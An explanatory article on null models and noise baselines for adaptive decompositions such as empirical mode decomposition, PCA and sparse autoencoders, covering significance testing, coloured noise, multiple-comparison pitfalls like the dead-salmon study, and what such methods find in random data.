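# Null models and noise baselines for adaptive decompositions of neural networks

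## What is an adaptive decomposition, and what is a null model?

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It often begins by splitting the numbers that make up a network's internal activity into simpler parts that a person can examine one at a time. An adaptive decomposition is a method that computes those parts from the data instead of taking them from a predefined list. Such methods can return neat-looking parts even for random numbers. To test whether the parts reflect anything a network has learned, researchers run the same method on a null model, which is a system or dataset built to lack the structure in question. The score on the null model is called the noise baseline, and the score on the real network can be interpreted only by comparison with it.

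### Fixed and adaptive methods

The eight numbers 1, 6, 3, 8, 5, 10, 7, 12 form a zigzag that drifts upwards. Fourier analysis, the standard fixed method, writes any series of eight values as a constant plus waves that complete one, two, three and four cycles over the series. The waves are the same for every dataset, and only their amplitudes and phases change. The drift in this series is not a wave, so Fourier analysis spreads it over all four. The fastest wave therefore has an amplitude of 2.5, although the zigzag swings by only 2 either side of its midline.

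Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) starts from the peaks and troughs of the series it decomposes. Huang describes the procedure, which he calls sifting, in *Introduction to the Hilbert Huang Transform and Its Related Mathematical Problems*. The analyst joins all the peaks with one smooth curve and all the troughs with another, then subtracts the average of the two curves from the data. In the example, the peaks 6, 8 and 10 lie on one rising line and the troughs 3, 5 and 7 on another. The average of the two lines, extended to both ends of the series, rises from 3 to 10 in steps of 1. Subtracting it leaves −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2.

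That remainder is an intrinsic mode function (IMF), EMD's name for a component. It meets two conditions set by Huang. The number of peaks and troughs differs from the number of zero crossings by at most one, and the upper and lower curves average to zero everywhere. Real data usually needs more than one pass, and Huang's test series needed twelve before the first IMF appeared. The analyst then subtracts the IMF and sifts what is left, repeating this until only a trend remains. Huang admits that this freedom makes it difficult to give the method a firm theory. EMD also extracts oscillations from white noise, a random series whose values are independent.

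Principal component analysis (PCA) does something similar for a cloud of points. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, call PCA adaptive because the dataset at hand defines the new variables.

### What there is to decompose in a network

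Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. The weights start as random draws (random initialisation), and training adjusts them in many small steps until the model predicts the next token well. An untrained network also has layers and activations, and researchers can decompose them too.

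Activations are hard to interpret one number, or neuron, at a time, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space.

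Two features can share a single number with little loss if they are rare and the readout is nonlinear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest worked example. Each feature is either 0 or 1, each is present with probability *p*, and the network stores the first minus the second. A stored 1 means that the first feature is present, and a stored −1 means the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, which is also the value stored when neither is present. If *p* is 1%, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A ReLU readout recovers 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% in this case, while the best linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

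*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks, where features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes, but calls it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, though the directions stay perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. This doubt matters because a method that looks for feature directions will return some in either case.

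### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used tool for this job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. The units are its latents. In slightly simplified notation, the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline is:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

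x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation. The encoder, made up of the matrix E and the offsets b and c, determines which latents are active and how strongly. Its output z is the sparse code, a long list of mostly zeros. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent contributes when it is active, and the sum of these contributions is the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the average loss over many activations. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the values in z multiplied by a constant λ, so more activity increases the loss.

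A cloud of points in a plane shows how an SAE can recover structure that PCA cannot. Suppose that every point lies on one of three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart, with the same spread of distances on each. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show three features in two dimensions. Consider an SAE with zero offsets and three latents whose encoder and decoder directions are the three arrows. For a point at distance *t* along the first arrow, the encoder computes *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the decoder returns the point exactly. PCA cannot identify the arrows because the variance is equal in all directions, so any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. The SAE fails when all three features are active at equal strength, because they add up to zero and no decoder of any kind can distinguish that case from one in which no feature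 is active.

The penalty is lower when the values in z are smaller, so training pushes all of them down, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and use TopK, an activation function that keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting it by tuning λ. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which applies SAEs to reasoning in language models, adopts TopK to avoid the shrinkage.

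These dictionaries of directions can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and 7% of its latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. Without measures to prevent this, up to 90% died. Gao and colleagues also describe a degenerate case that is relevant to null models, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token and a latent at every point in space. It would be as sparse as possible and reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would contain no structure.

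### How researchers score an SAE

Explained variance measures reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual formula, which in words and symbols is:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. On the three-arrow cloud, the SAE scores 1 and a single principal component scores 0.5.

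Loss recovered measures how well a reconstruction preserves the network's predictions. The researcher replaces the real activation with the reconstruction, runs the rest of the network, and compares the damage to its predictions with the damage from setting the activation to zero. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79%. Even a poor reconstruction can score well, because zeroing a layer can damage predictions so much. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

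An automated interpretability score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts where that latent is active. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the language model Claude was given passages on which a latent was active and wrote an explanation. Claude then used only that explanation to predict how active the latent would be on each token of 60 nine-token snippets. The score was the rank correlation between these 540 predictions and the true values.

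*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses variants that need less computation. In "detection", the model picks out the snippets that contain an activating token. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the snippets are marked, and the model predicts whether the marks are in the right places. For both scores, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Heap and colleagues compute them for 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE.

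A bad description of a latent can still get a good score. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still scored well, because the scoring method gave more weight to catching true cases than to avoiding false ones. Even a precise description does not show whether the network uses the latent.

### Null models, test statistics and p-values

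The zigzag from the beginning shows how a test against a null model works. Suppose someone claims that the order of the eight numbers follows a pattern. A suitable null model is the same eight numbers in random order, which keeps the values but destroys any pattern in their sequence. The comparison also needs a test statistic, a single number computed in the same way for the real data and the null model. Here it can be the number of turning points, which are values higher or lower than both their neighbours. The zigzag has six, the most that eight numbers can have, while random orders have four on average. This means that, on average, two thirds of the inner values in a random series are peaks or troughs, so a method like EMD, which relies on peaks and troughs, can produce components even when the series has no pattern.

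Of the 40,320 possible orders, 2,770 have all six turning points, so the p-value is 0.069, and this perfectly regular zigzag is not significant at the customary cut-off of 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues define the p-value in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the model were correct. Here those assumptions include the null hypothesis that the order is random. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a large p-value does not show that the order is random.

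If the series continues with four more numbers, 9, 14, 11 and 16, the p-value drops to 0.011. The effect size, meaning the magnitude of the difference, is unchanged because all the inner values are still turning points, compared with two thirds on average in random order. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* makes the same point with two groups whose means are 10 and 12 and whose standard deviations are 5. Three measurements per group give a p-value of 0.65, and 300 per group give 0.000001.

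This matters in practice for interpretability, where one evaluation can run over millions of tokens. With that much data, a trivial gap between a trained network and a random one may be highly significant, so the size of the gap is the number to look at first. *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate school* recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the estimate is. Greenland and colleagues also warn that a small p-value does not indicate which assumption failed. The null hypothesis may be false, or someone may have picked the result for publication because its p-value was small.

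### Structure, training and use

We can ask whether the activations have any structure, whether training created it, and whether the network uses it. Researchers often treat evidence on one of these questions as if it settled the others.

Noise or shuffled values can serve as the null model when testing for structure, but beating them proves little about learning, because text has patterns of its own and a network passes some of them on whatever its weights are. To control for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the overall distribution of the weights but scrambled their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents were active on only one token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not make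 much sense of them. They concluded that training had added something richer. This conclusion depends on their own reading of the latents of one very small model, but the control does show that single-token latents can appear without training.

Even structure that training did create may have little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve both the network's output and its later activations used two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the network's predictions. Covering such a direction still raises an SAE's explained variance.

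Testing whether a model uses a latent requires an intervention. One latent in the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Removing its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding the latent at a high value made the model write in Arabic script. The SAE was fitted only to one layer's activations, with no information about how the rest of the model used them, so fitting alone cannot easily explain why the latent's effects on the output match the text it responds to. However, Bricken and colleagues say they chose this latent and a few others because these were easy to analyse.

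The claim that a network uses a decomposition can also be stronger or weaker. Shi and colleagues separate three claims: that the network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation, that changing a feature alters behaviour through the pathway the researcher describes, and that the whole account predicts the results of new interventions. A substitute can produce all the same outputs as the original but compute them differently.

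## What does empirical mode decomposition find in white noise?

White noise has no dominant period, but EMD always extracts oscillations from it. About a thousand random values yield roughly nine IMFs, each with about twice the period of the one before. This pattern is regular enough to serve as a noise baseline, so an IMF from real data deserves attention only if it has more energy than an IMF of the same period from white noise.

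### The sifting algorithm

The zigzag in the earlier example needed only straight lines and one pass. For real data, Huang and Wu (2008), in *A Review on Hilbert-Huang Transform*, use cubic splines, which are smoothly joined cubic polynomials. One spline joins the peaks and another joins the troughs. These curves are called envelopes, and their average is the local mean. Subtracting a curved local mean can create new peaks and troughs, so one pass is rarely enough. An IMF must have matching counts of extrema (peaks and troughs) and zero crossings, which is easy to check, and a local mean of zero. The local mean of real data never reaches exactly zero, so the analyst has to decide how close is close enough.

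The original stopping rule ends the sifting when the squared difference between two successive passes, divided by the squared size of the earlier one, falls below a chosen threshold. Huang and Wu object that nothing determines how small the threshold should be, and that a small difference does not guarantee that the counts of extrema and zero crossings match. They instead stop once the two counts differ by at most one and have stayed the same for S passes in a row. They recommend an S between 3 and 8, but admit that any choice is ad hoc.

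Luukko, Helske and Räsänen (2017), in *Introducing libeemd*, warn that too many sifting passes can remove all variation in amplitude, leaving a wave of constant height. By default, their software uses S = 4 and at most 50 passes. It also adds extrema beyond both ends of the data, because a spline fits badly where it has neighbouring extrema on only one side, and the resulting errors spread inwards with each pass. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *On intrinsic mode function*, prove that the envelopes used in practice only approximate the true envelope. Different settings can therefore produce different IMFs from the same series.

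In all these cases the IMFs and the final remainder add up to the original series, because the algorithm works only by subtraction. EMD reconstructs noise as perfectly as a real signal, so reconstruction quality is no help in telling them apart.

### How EMD divides up noise

EMD has no formula from which to derive its behaviour on noise, so researchers have studied it by simulation. In *Empirical Mode Decomposition as a Filter Bank*, Flandrin, Rilling and Gonçalvés (2004) generated 5,000 series of 512 points for each of several kinds of noise, including white noise. They decomposed every series and averaged the frequency spectra separately for the first IMFs, the second IMFs and so on. The first IMF contained mainly the upper half of the frequency range, and each later IMF contained roughly the upper half of the remaining range.

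A set of filters that splits frequencies in this way is called a dyadic filter bank. Wavelet analysis, an older method for studying signals at several scales, uses one by design. EMD has no predefined filters, but its average output on noise looks much like the output of a dyadic filter bank.

The number of zero crossings gives a more precise measure, because the mean period doubles when the number halves. In *Empirical Mode Decompositions as Data-Driven Wavelet-Like Expansions*, a longer account of these experiments, Flandrin and Gonçalvès (2004) report that for white noise the number fell by a factor of 2.01 from one IMF to the next. In *A study of the characteristics of white noise*, Wu and Huang (2004) independently found the same doubling of the mean period. They also found that the IMF spectra all have the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the period.

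The number of IMFs grows with the logarithm of the length of the series because the mean period about doubles from each IMF to the next. Two thirds of the inner values in a random series are turning points, so there is a peak about every three points, and the first IMF has a mean period of about three. The next ones have periods of about 6, 12, 24 and so on. For a series of 512 points, the first eight of these periods are shorter than the series and the ninth would be longer. Flandrin and Gonçalvès never got fewer than seven IMFs from 512 points, and they give the typical maximum for N points as on the order of log₂ N, which here is 9.

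The division into octaves is clean only on average. *Noise Corruption of Empirical Mode Decomposition and Its Effect on Instantaneous Frequency* (Kaslovsky and Meyer, 2010) reports that the band edges in a single series of white noise drifted over time, with some mixing between neighbouring IMFs.

An experiment on a single sharp pulse, rather than a random series, suggests that much of the pattern comes from the algorithm. In *Sur la décomposition modale empirique*, Flandrin and Gonçalvès decomposed the pulse after adding faint noise so that EMD would have extrema to connect. Averaged over 5,000 runs, the second through fifth IMFs were stretched copies of one another, each about 1.8 times as wide as the one before. Their common shape was very close to a wavelet built from cubic splines, the type of curve EMD used to draw the envelopes.

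### Why energy times period is constant

Wu and Huang's test uses the energy of an IMF to check whether it is noise. The periods alone are not enough, because noise produces the same sequence of periods every time. The energy density *E* of an IMF is the average of its squared values, and in white noise it depends on the period in a simple way.

White noise has the same power *C* at every frequency. Suppose that an IMF centred on frequency *f* covers exactly one octave, from *f*/√2 to √2*f*. Its energy is the power multiplied by the width of the band:

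E = C(√2f − f/√2) = Cf/√2

The mean period *P* is 1/*f*, so *E* × *P* = *C*/√2, which is the same for every IMF. An IMF with twice the period has half the energy. The IMFs of white noise should therefore lie along a straight line with a slope of −1 on a plot of energy against period with logarithmic scales. The derivation treats the bands as sharp and exactly one octave wide, which they are not, but Flandrin and Gonçalvès's simulations showed the predicted fall in energy from the second IMF onwards.

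### The chi-squared test

The IMFs of any one noise series scatter around this line, so a test also needs an estimate of how much scatter to expect from noise. Wu and Huang reasoned that if the values of an IMF are normally distributed, its energy should follow a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent, normally distributed values. The number of values in the sum is called the degrees of freedom.

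An IMF of N points has fewer than N degrees of freedom, because neighbouring points on a slow wave are almost equal. For a series scaled to a variance of 1, Wu and Huang set the number to N times the expected energy density. They reason that in white noise a band with a sixteenth of the energy covers a sixteenth of the frequency range, so it contains about a sixteenth of the independent information in the series.

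In a series of 1,024 points, an IMF with an expected energy of 1/16 has 1,024/16 = 64 degrees of freedom. The 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom is 83.7, so the IMF must have at least 83.7/64 = 1.31 times its expected energy to pass. The table gives the same calculation for other IMFs of the series, assuming that energy halves exactly from each one to the next.

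| IMF | Approximate mean period, in points | Expected energy | Degrees of freedom | Multiple of expected energy needed to pass the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1/4 | 256 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 24 | 1/16 | 64 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 96 | 1/64 | 16 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 384 | 1/256 | 4 | 2.37 |

On the plot of energy against period, these thresholds form a curve above the expected line, and the low percentiles form another below it. The two curves move apart as the period grows. In their review, Huang and Wu draw the 1st and 99th percentiles for a satellite record of atmospheric temperature and count any IMF above the upper curve as significant. Under that stricter rule, the eighth IMF in the table would need 3.3 times its expected energy to count as significant. It completes fewer than three cycles in the whole series, and noise can easily produce two or three large swings.

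Testing each IMF separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If seven IMFs are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 30% of pure noise series will contain at least one that passes. Scaling the series to a variance of 1 can cause the opposite error, because the test then treats all the variance as noise. One strong oscillation raises the expected noise energy at every period, so a weaker real one may fail.

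### Where the chi-squared model breaks down

The first IMF does not fit the model. It jumps from peak to trough within a point or two, so few of its values are near zero. Flandrin and Gonçalvès found that its histogram has two humps, one for the peaks and one for the troughs, while the histograms of the later IMFs looked Gaussian.

This can make the first IMF appear significant in real analyses. *New Time-Resolved, Multi-Band Flares In The GJ 65 System With gPhoton* (2022) searched for pulsations in ultraviolet flares from a nearby star system. The first, and fastest, IMF had a period near 20 seconds and passed the significance test at the 99% level, but the corresponding Fourier peak was well below its own threshold. The study disregarded this IMF because the test does not apply to the fastest component.

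Whether the later IMFs are normally distributed is disputed. Schlotthauer, Torres and colleagues (2009), in *EMD of Gaussian White Noise*, point out that earlier studies judged normality by the look of histograms, without a formal test. They generated about a million normally distributed random values and decomposed them in windows ranging from 1,024 points to the whole series, with different limits on the number of sifting passes. For the 1,024-point windows, the test rejected normality every time. For the whole series, the test failed to reject it in only five combinations of IMF and limit, including the third, fourth and fifth IMFs with a limit of 15 passes.

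A rejection based on a million values may reflect a trivial departure, and the test assumes that the values are independent, but the points of a slow IMF are not. The shapes of the distributions are better evidence. With a limit of five passes, the distributions were close to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. With unlimited passes on the full series, the distributions of several IMFs had two or three peaks. The number of passes mattered much less for the short windows, where sifting usually stopped after about ten passes even without a limit.

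Heavy tails make the energy vary more. If the 64 independent values in the worked example followed a Laplace distribution, their total energy would vary about 1.6 times as much as the chi-squared model predicts, and noise would exceed the 1.31 threshold more than 5% of the time. The printed thresholds therefore depend on the sifting settings, and an analyst who changes those settings should check the thresholds by simulation.

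Even an IMF that passes correctly may not be a single oscillation. Kaslovsky and Meyer added white noise to a signal made of two waves, one with a steady frequency and one with a rising frequency. EMD returned eleven components, counting the final trend. The first four were mainly noise and the last four were nearly pure waves, but the three in between mixed signal with noise. Such a mixture can have more energy than noise alone but no meaningful period. Conversely, Luukko and colleagues note that a single natural time scale is often spread over several IMFs, which the analyst has to add together.

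### When the background is not white

Many measurements fluctuate more strongly at low frequencies than at high ones even when they contain no oscillation. Researchers call this coloured noise and often model its power as proportional to 1/*f*^α. White noise has α = 0, pink noise has α = 1, and a random walk, also called red noise, has α of about 2. Adding up this power over one octave, as before, gives:

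E ∝ P^(α − 1)

For α = 0 this is the white-noise rule. For α = 1 all IMFs have the same expected energy, and for α = 2 energy grows in proportion to the period.

The wrong null model can make pure noise look highly significant. Suppose that a series of 1,024 points is pink noise and that its energy is divided equally among eight IMFs, so that each has 1/8. The fourth IMF then has twice the energy listed in the table for white noise, the sixth has 8 times and the eighth has 32 times. All three would pass easily, and an analyst could report three slow cycles that do not exist. The test would correctly reject white noise, but that does not show that the series contains cycles.

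The spacing of the periods does not show whether the noise is white. Flandrin and Gonçalvès ran their experiments on fractional Gaussian noise, a family of noises set by one parameter, the Hurst exponent *H*. White noise has *H* = 0.5. At higher values, high points tend to follow high points and the series drifts in long swings, while at lower values it tends to reverse direction. As *H* went from 0.1 to 0.9, the factor between the periods of successive IMFs only moved from 1.95 to 2.11.

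The energies of the IMFs carry information about the noise that their periods alone don't show. Flandrin and Gonçalvès used the rate at which energy changed from one IMF to the next to estimate *H* in 1,000 series of 1,024 points. The average estimate was 0.798 when the true value was 0.8, and 0.521 for white noise. The method was inaccurate for low values of *H*, returning 0.253 when the true value was 0.1.

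Solar physicists face this problem because light from the Sun often has a background of coloured noise. *Novel data analysis techniques in coronal seismology* (2021), a review of methods for studying waves in the Sun's outer atmosphere, describes an urgent need to include coloured noise in EMD significance tests. *A blueprint of state-of-the-art techniques for detecting quasi-periodic pulsations* (2019) describes such a test. The analyst fits a power law to the Fourier spectrum to estimate α, calculates confidence levels for noise with that α, and leaves out the first IMF. The fitted law has a break because coloured noise dominates at low frequencies and white noise at high ones.

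The simple rule for degrees of freedom also fails in coloured noise, because the points of the series are not independent. *Cycle dependency of a quasi-biennial variability in the solar interior* (2022), a search for a roughly two-year cycle inside the Sun, therefore treats the degrees of freedom as unknown and determines confidence levels by simulation.

Some researchers use simulation instead of the chi-squared formula. In the method described in Huang and Wu's review, the analyst generates many noise series with the same length and autocorrelation (correlation with delayed copies of itself) as the data, decomposes them all, and checks where the energy of the real IMF falls among the energies of the simulated IMFs. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, can include the first IMF, and automatically reflects the chosen stopping rule. The only drawback Huang and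 Wu mention is the computing time, which they consider minor.

Fitting the noise model too closely to the data can hide real cycles, and more computing cannot remove this risk. A real slow oscillation in the data also affects the estimated autocorrelation or α. The simulated noise then has extra energy at long periods, which makes the oscillation harder to detect. A white-noise null instead tends to produce false cycles in such data.

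### Adding noise on purpose

Ensemble EMD uses the behaviour of noise to correct mode mixing, a fault of ordinary EMD in which one IMF contains very different time scales. If a fast oscillation comes and goes, the first IMF contains that oscillation while it is present and something slower when it stops. Mode mixing also makes EMD sensitive to small changes in the data. Huang and Wu compare two slightly different versions of the same satellite temperature record. The third IMF slowed markedly around 1990 and 2002 in one version but not in the other.

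In ensemble EMD, the analyst adds white noise to the data, decomposes the sum, and repeats this many times with different noise. The first component is the average of all the first IMFs, the second is the average of all the second IMFs, and so on. The added noise has oscillations at every scale, so each run divides the frequencies into roughly the same octave bands, and each piece of the signal falls into the band that matches its scale. Averaging then cancels most of the noise. With 100 runs and noise whose standard deviation was a fifth of the data's, the two temperature records gave much more similar components.

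The leftover noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 leaves about 0.02 after 100 runs, and about 0.013 after the 250 runs that Luukko and colleagues use by default. Because some noise always remains, the components no longer add up exactly to the original data. A later variant, CEEMDAN, restores the exact sum by averaging each component over all runs before extracting the next. The averaged components may also not meet the formal definition of an IMF, so Huang and Wu suggest sifting them again.

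Agreement between two ensemble decompositions is good evidence that they are stable, but they agree partly because the added noise imposes the same octave bands on both. Evenly spaced periods are therefore even less informative here than in ordinary EMD. The averaging also changes the statistics of the components. In a preliminary experiment with 500 runs and five sifting passes, Schlotthauer and colleagues could reject normality only for the first component of white noise, whereas they had rejected it throughout for ordinary EMD with five passes. A noise baseline for ensemble EMD therefore has to come from noise series put through the whole ensemble procedure.

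## Why do methods that fit their own components find order in noise?

EMD returns evenly spaced oscillations from white noise, and other adaptive methods also find order in noise. This can happen for three reasons. The method may guarantee the property that the researcher takes for a discovery. The result may be the best of many candidates, which can look impressive even when the candidates are random. Or the noise may have a regular shape, which the method describes correctly and the researcher misreads.

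### Properties that the method guarantees

Every IMF oscillates because EMD keeps sifting until it does. Similarly, every code from a TopK SAE is sparse. An SAE with 16,384 latents and *k* = 32 never activates more than 0.2% of them, whether the input is an activation from a trained network or a list of random numbers. PCA sorts its components by variance, so a plot of the variances slopes downwards even if the true variance is the same in every direction.

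jPCA, a neuroscience method, favours rotating patterns in the activity of groups of neurons. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point to a study in which jPCA found rotations that did not exist.

A property of a decomposition is evidence about the network only if the method could have failed to produce it. Sparsity is not evidence, because the method imposes it. Explained variance at a fixed sparsity might be, because 32 active latents may not be enough for a good reconstruction.

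### The best of many candidates

Suppose a researcher has 300 sentences labelled as positive or negative and wants to know which of 16,384 components track sentiment. If all the components are pure noise, their correlations with the label will vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. About 819 components will still pass the usual significance cut-off of 0.05.

The largest of 16,384 independent, normally distributed values is on average about four standard deviations above the mean. The best component will therefore have a correlation of about 0.23 with the label, or 0.24 if the researcher also accepts negative correlations. A correlation of 0.23 over 300 sentences has a p-value below 0.0001, but that p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the component before looking at the data.

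The size of this effect depends much more on the number of sentences than on the number of candidates. With 16 million noise components, the number of latents in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, the best correlation rises only to about 0.31. Using 1,200 sentences instead of 300 halves the best correlation.

Combining several candidates makes chance correlations much larger. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the distribution of the highest correlation that a combination of *s* unrelated variables can reach. If the variables are independent and the sample is large, the square of this correlation is roughly the sum of the *s* largest individual squared correlations. By this formula, the best five of the 16,384 noise components would together have a correlation of about 0.5 with the sentiment labels.

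Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with gene activity in 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. Pure noise could fit the data as well. If a search adds one column at a time, the best of 47,292 random columns explains at least a sixth of the remaining variance at each step. After 25 steps only about 1% is left, so the correlation is above 0.99. Real genes are correlated with one another, so they offer fewer independent candidates, and the correlation expected by chance is lower. Fan and colleagues estimate this chance correlation by a resampling procedure that accounts for the correlations between genes.

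The best-known demonstration of the problem is a brain scan of a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at the 0.001 level, and several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

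About eight voxels should pass by chance at that level. Sixteen is not much more, because smoothing the images gave neighbouring voxels similar values, so false positives came in clumps. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had made such a correction. In *NeuroImage*, 193 out of 260 had, and about a quarter had not. Many researchers relied instead on a stricter cut-off and a minimum cluster size, but simulations had shown that a cut-off of 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels almost always finds something in noise. *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, criticizes the frequent use of the salmon as proof that brain scans are unreliable. The experiment was about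 a missing correction, and the corrected analysis gave the right answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The experiment averages each layer's activations over each of 300 film-review sentences, then correlates the principal components of these averages with the sentiment of the review. Some components pass the 5% significance test before correction, although the network is untrained. The paper calls this the easy case because correcting for the number of tests removes the effect. Such a correction does not help when an effect in a trained network is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

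Selection also inflates the size of an effect, which Bennett and colleagues treat as a separate error. When a researcher picks a component for its high correlation, part of that correlation is due to luck, or all of it if the component is pure noise. On 300 new sentences, the selected noise component would have an expected correlation of zero. Testing on new data is a good remedy, provided that the researcher picks the component before looking at that data.

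An SAE selects latents separately for each input, activating only those that match it best. For random vectors with 768 dimensions, a common width for small language models, and equal variance in all directions, a direction fixed in advance explains on average 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%. The best match among 16,384 random directions explains about 2%. If the encoder keeps the 32 best matches and the decoder adds them up with suitable scaling, the reconstruction explains about 30% of the variance, compared with 4% for 32 fixed orthogonal directions. This example involves no training and the data contains nothing to learn, so explaining 30% of the variance would not show that an SAE of this size had learned anything.

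### Searching for an interesting view

Projection pursuit is a family of methods that search for the direction along which a cloud of points looks most interesting. The researcher chooses how to measure interest, for example by how strongly the points separate into clusters. There are infinitely many directions to search.

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied what such a search can find in structureless data. Their data points are independent draws from a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, so every direction is equally uninteresting. The answer depends on the ratio of the number of dimensions, *p*, to the number of points, *n*, as both grow:

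- If *p*/*n* goes to infinity, there are directions along which the points approximate any distribution whatsoever.
- If *p*/*n* settles at a positive number, some distributions are out of reach, but the points can still imitate various non-normal ones.
- If *p*/*n* goes to zero, the points look normally distributed along every direction.

In the extreme case, we choose a direction so that, of 100 random points in 10,000 dimensions, the first 50 project to −1 and the other 50 to +1. This gives 100 equations for the direction's 10,000 coordinates, so an exact solution exists, and a plot along it shows two perfectly tight clusters. New points from the same source form a single bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 if the direction is the shortest vector that solves the equations.

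Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, study the case where the number of samples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion, and give limits on which distributions can appear in projections. This case is realistic for small interpretability experiments. With 300 sentences and 768 dimensions, any labelling of the sentences, even a random one, has some direction that separates the classes perfectly. An SAE trained on many millions of tokens is much closer to the case where every projection of Gaussian noise looks like a bell curve, so a strongly non-normal direction in such a large sample is unlikely to come from the search alone.

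Bickel and colleagues also found that when *p* and *n* grow in proportion, the problem disappears if the search is limited to a few of the *p* variables at a time. SAEs do not meet this condition, because each decoder direction can use every coordinate of the activation even though the codes are sparse.

### Noise with a shape of its own

Even unstructured noise has a characteristic profile under PCA. Suppose that the data has 1,000 dimensions, that the true variance is 1 in every direction, and that there are 4,000 samples. The estimated variances of the components will not all be close to 1. For large samples of independent noise with variance σ², the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the range in which they fall:

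λ₋ = σ²(1 − √(p/n))²

λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(p/n))²

Here *p*/*n* is 1/4, so the estimates run from 0.25 to 2.25, and the first component appears to have nine times the variance of the last. With 100,000 samples the range would be 0.81 to 1.21. The spread is wide partly because PCA picks the direction with the highest variance after seeing the data. With 4,000 samples, the estimated variance along a direction fixed in advance is typically within a few per cent of the true value.

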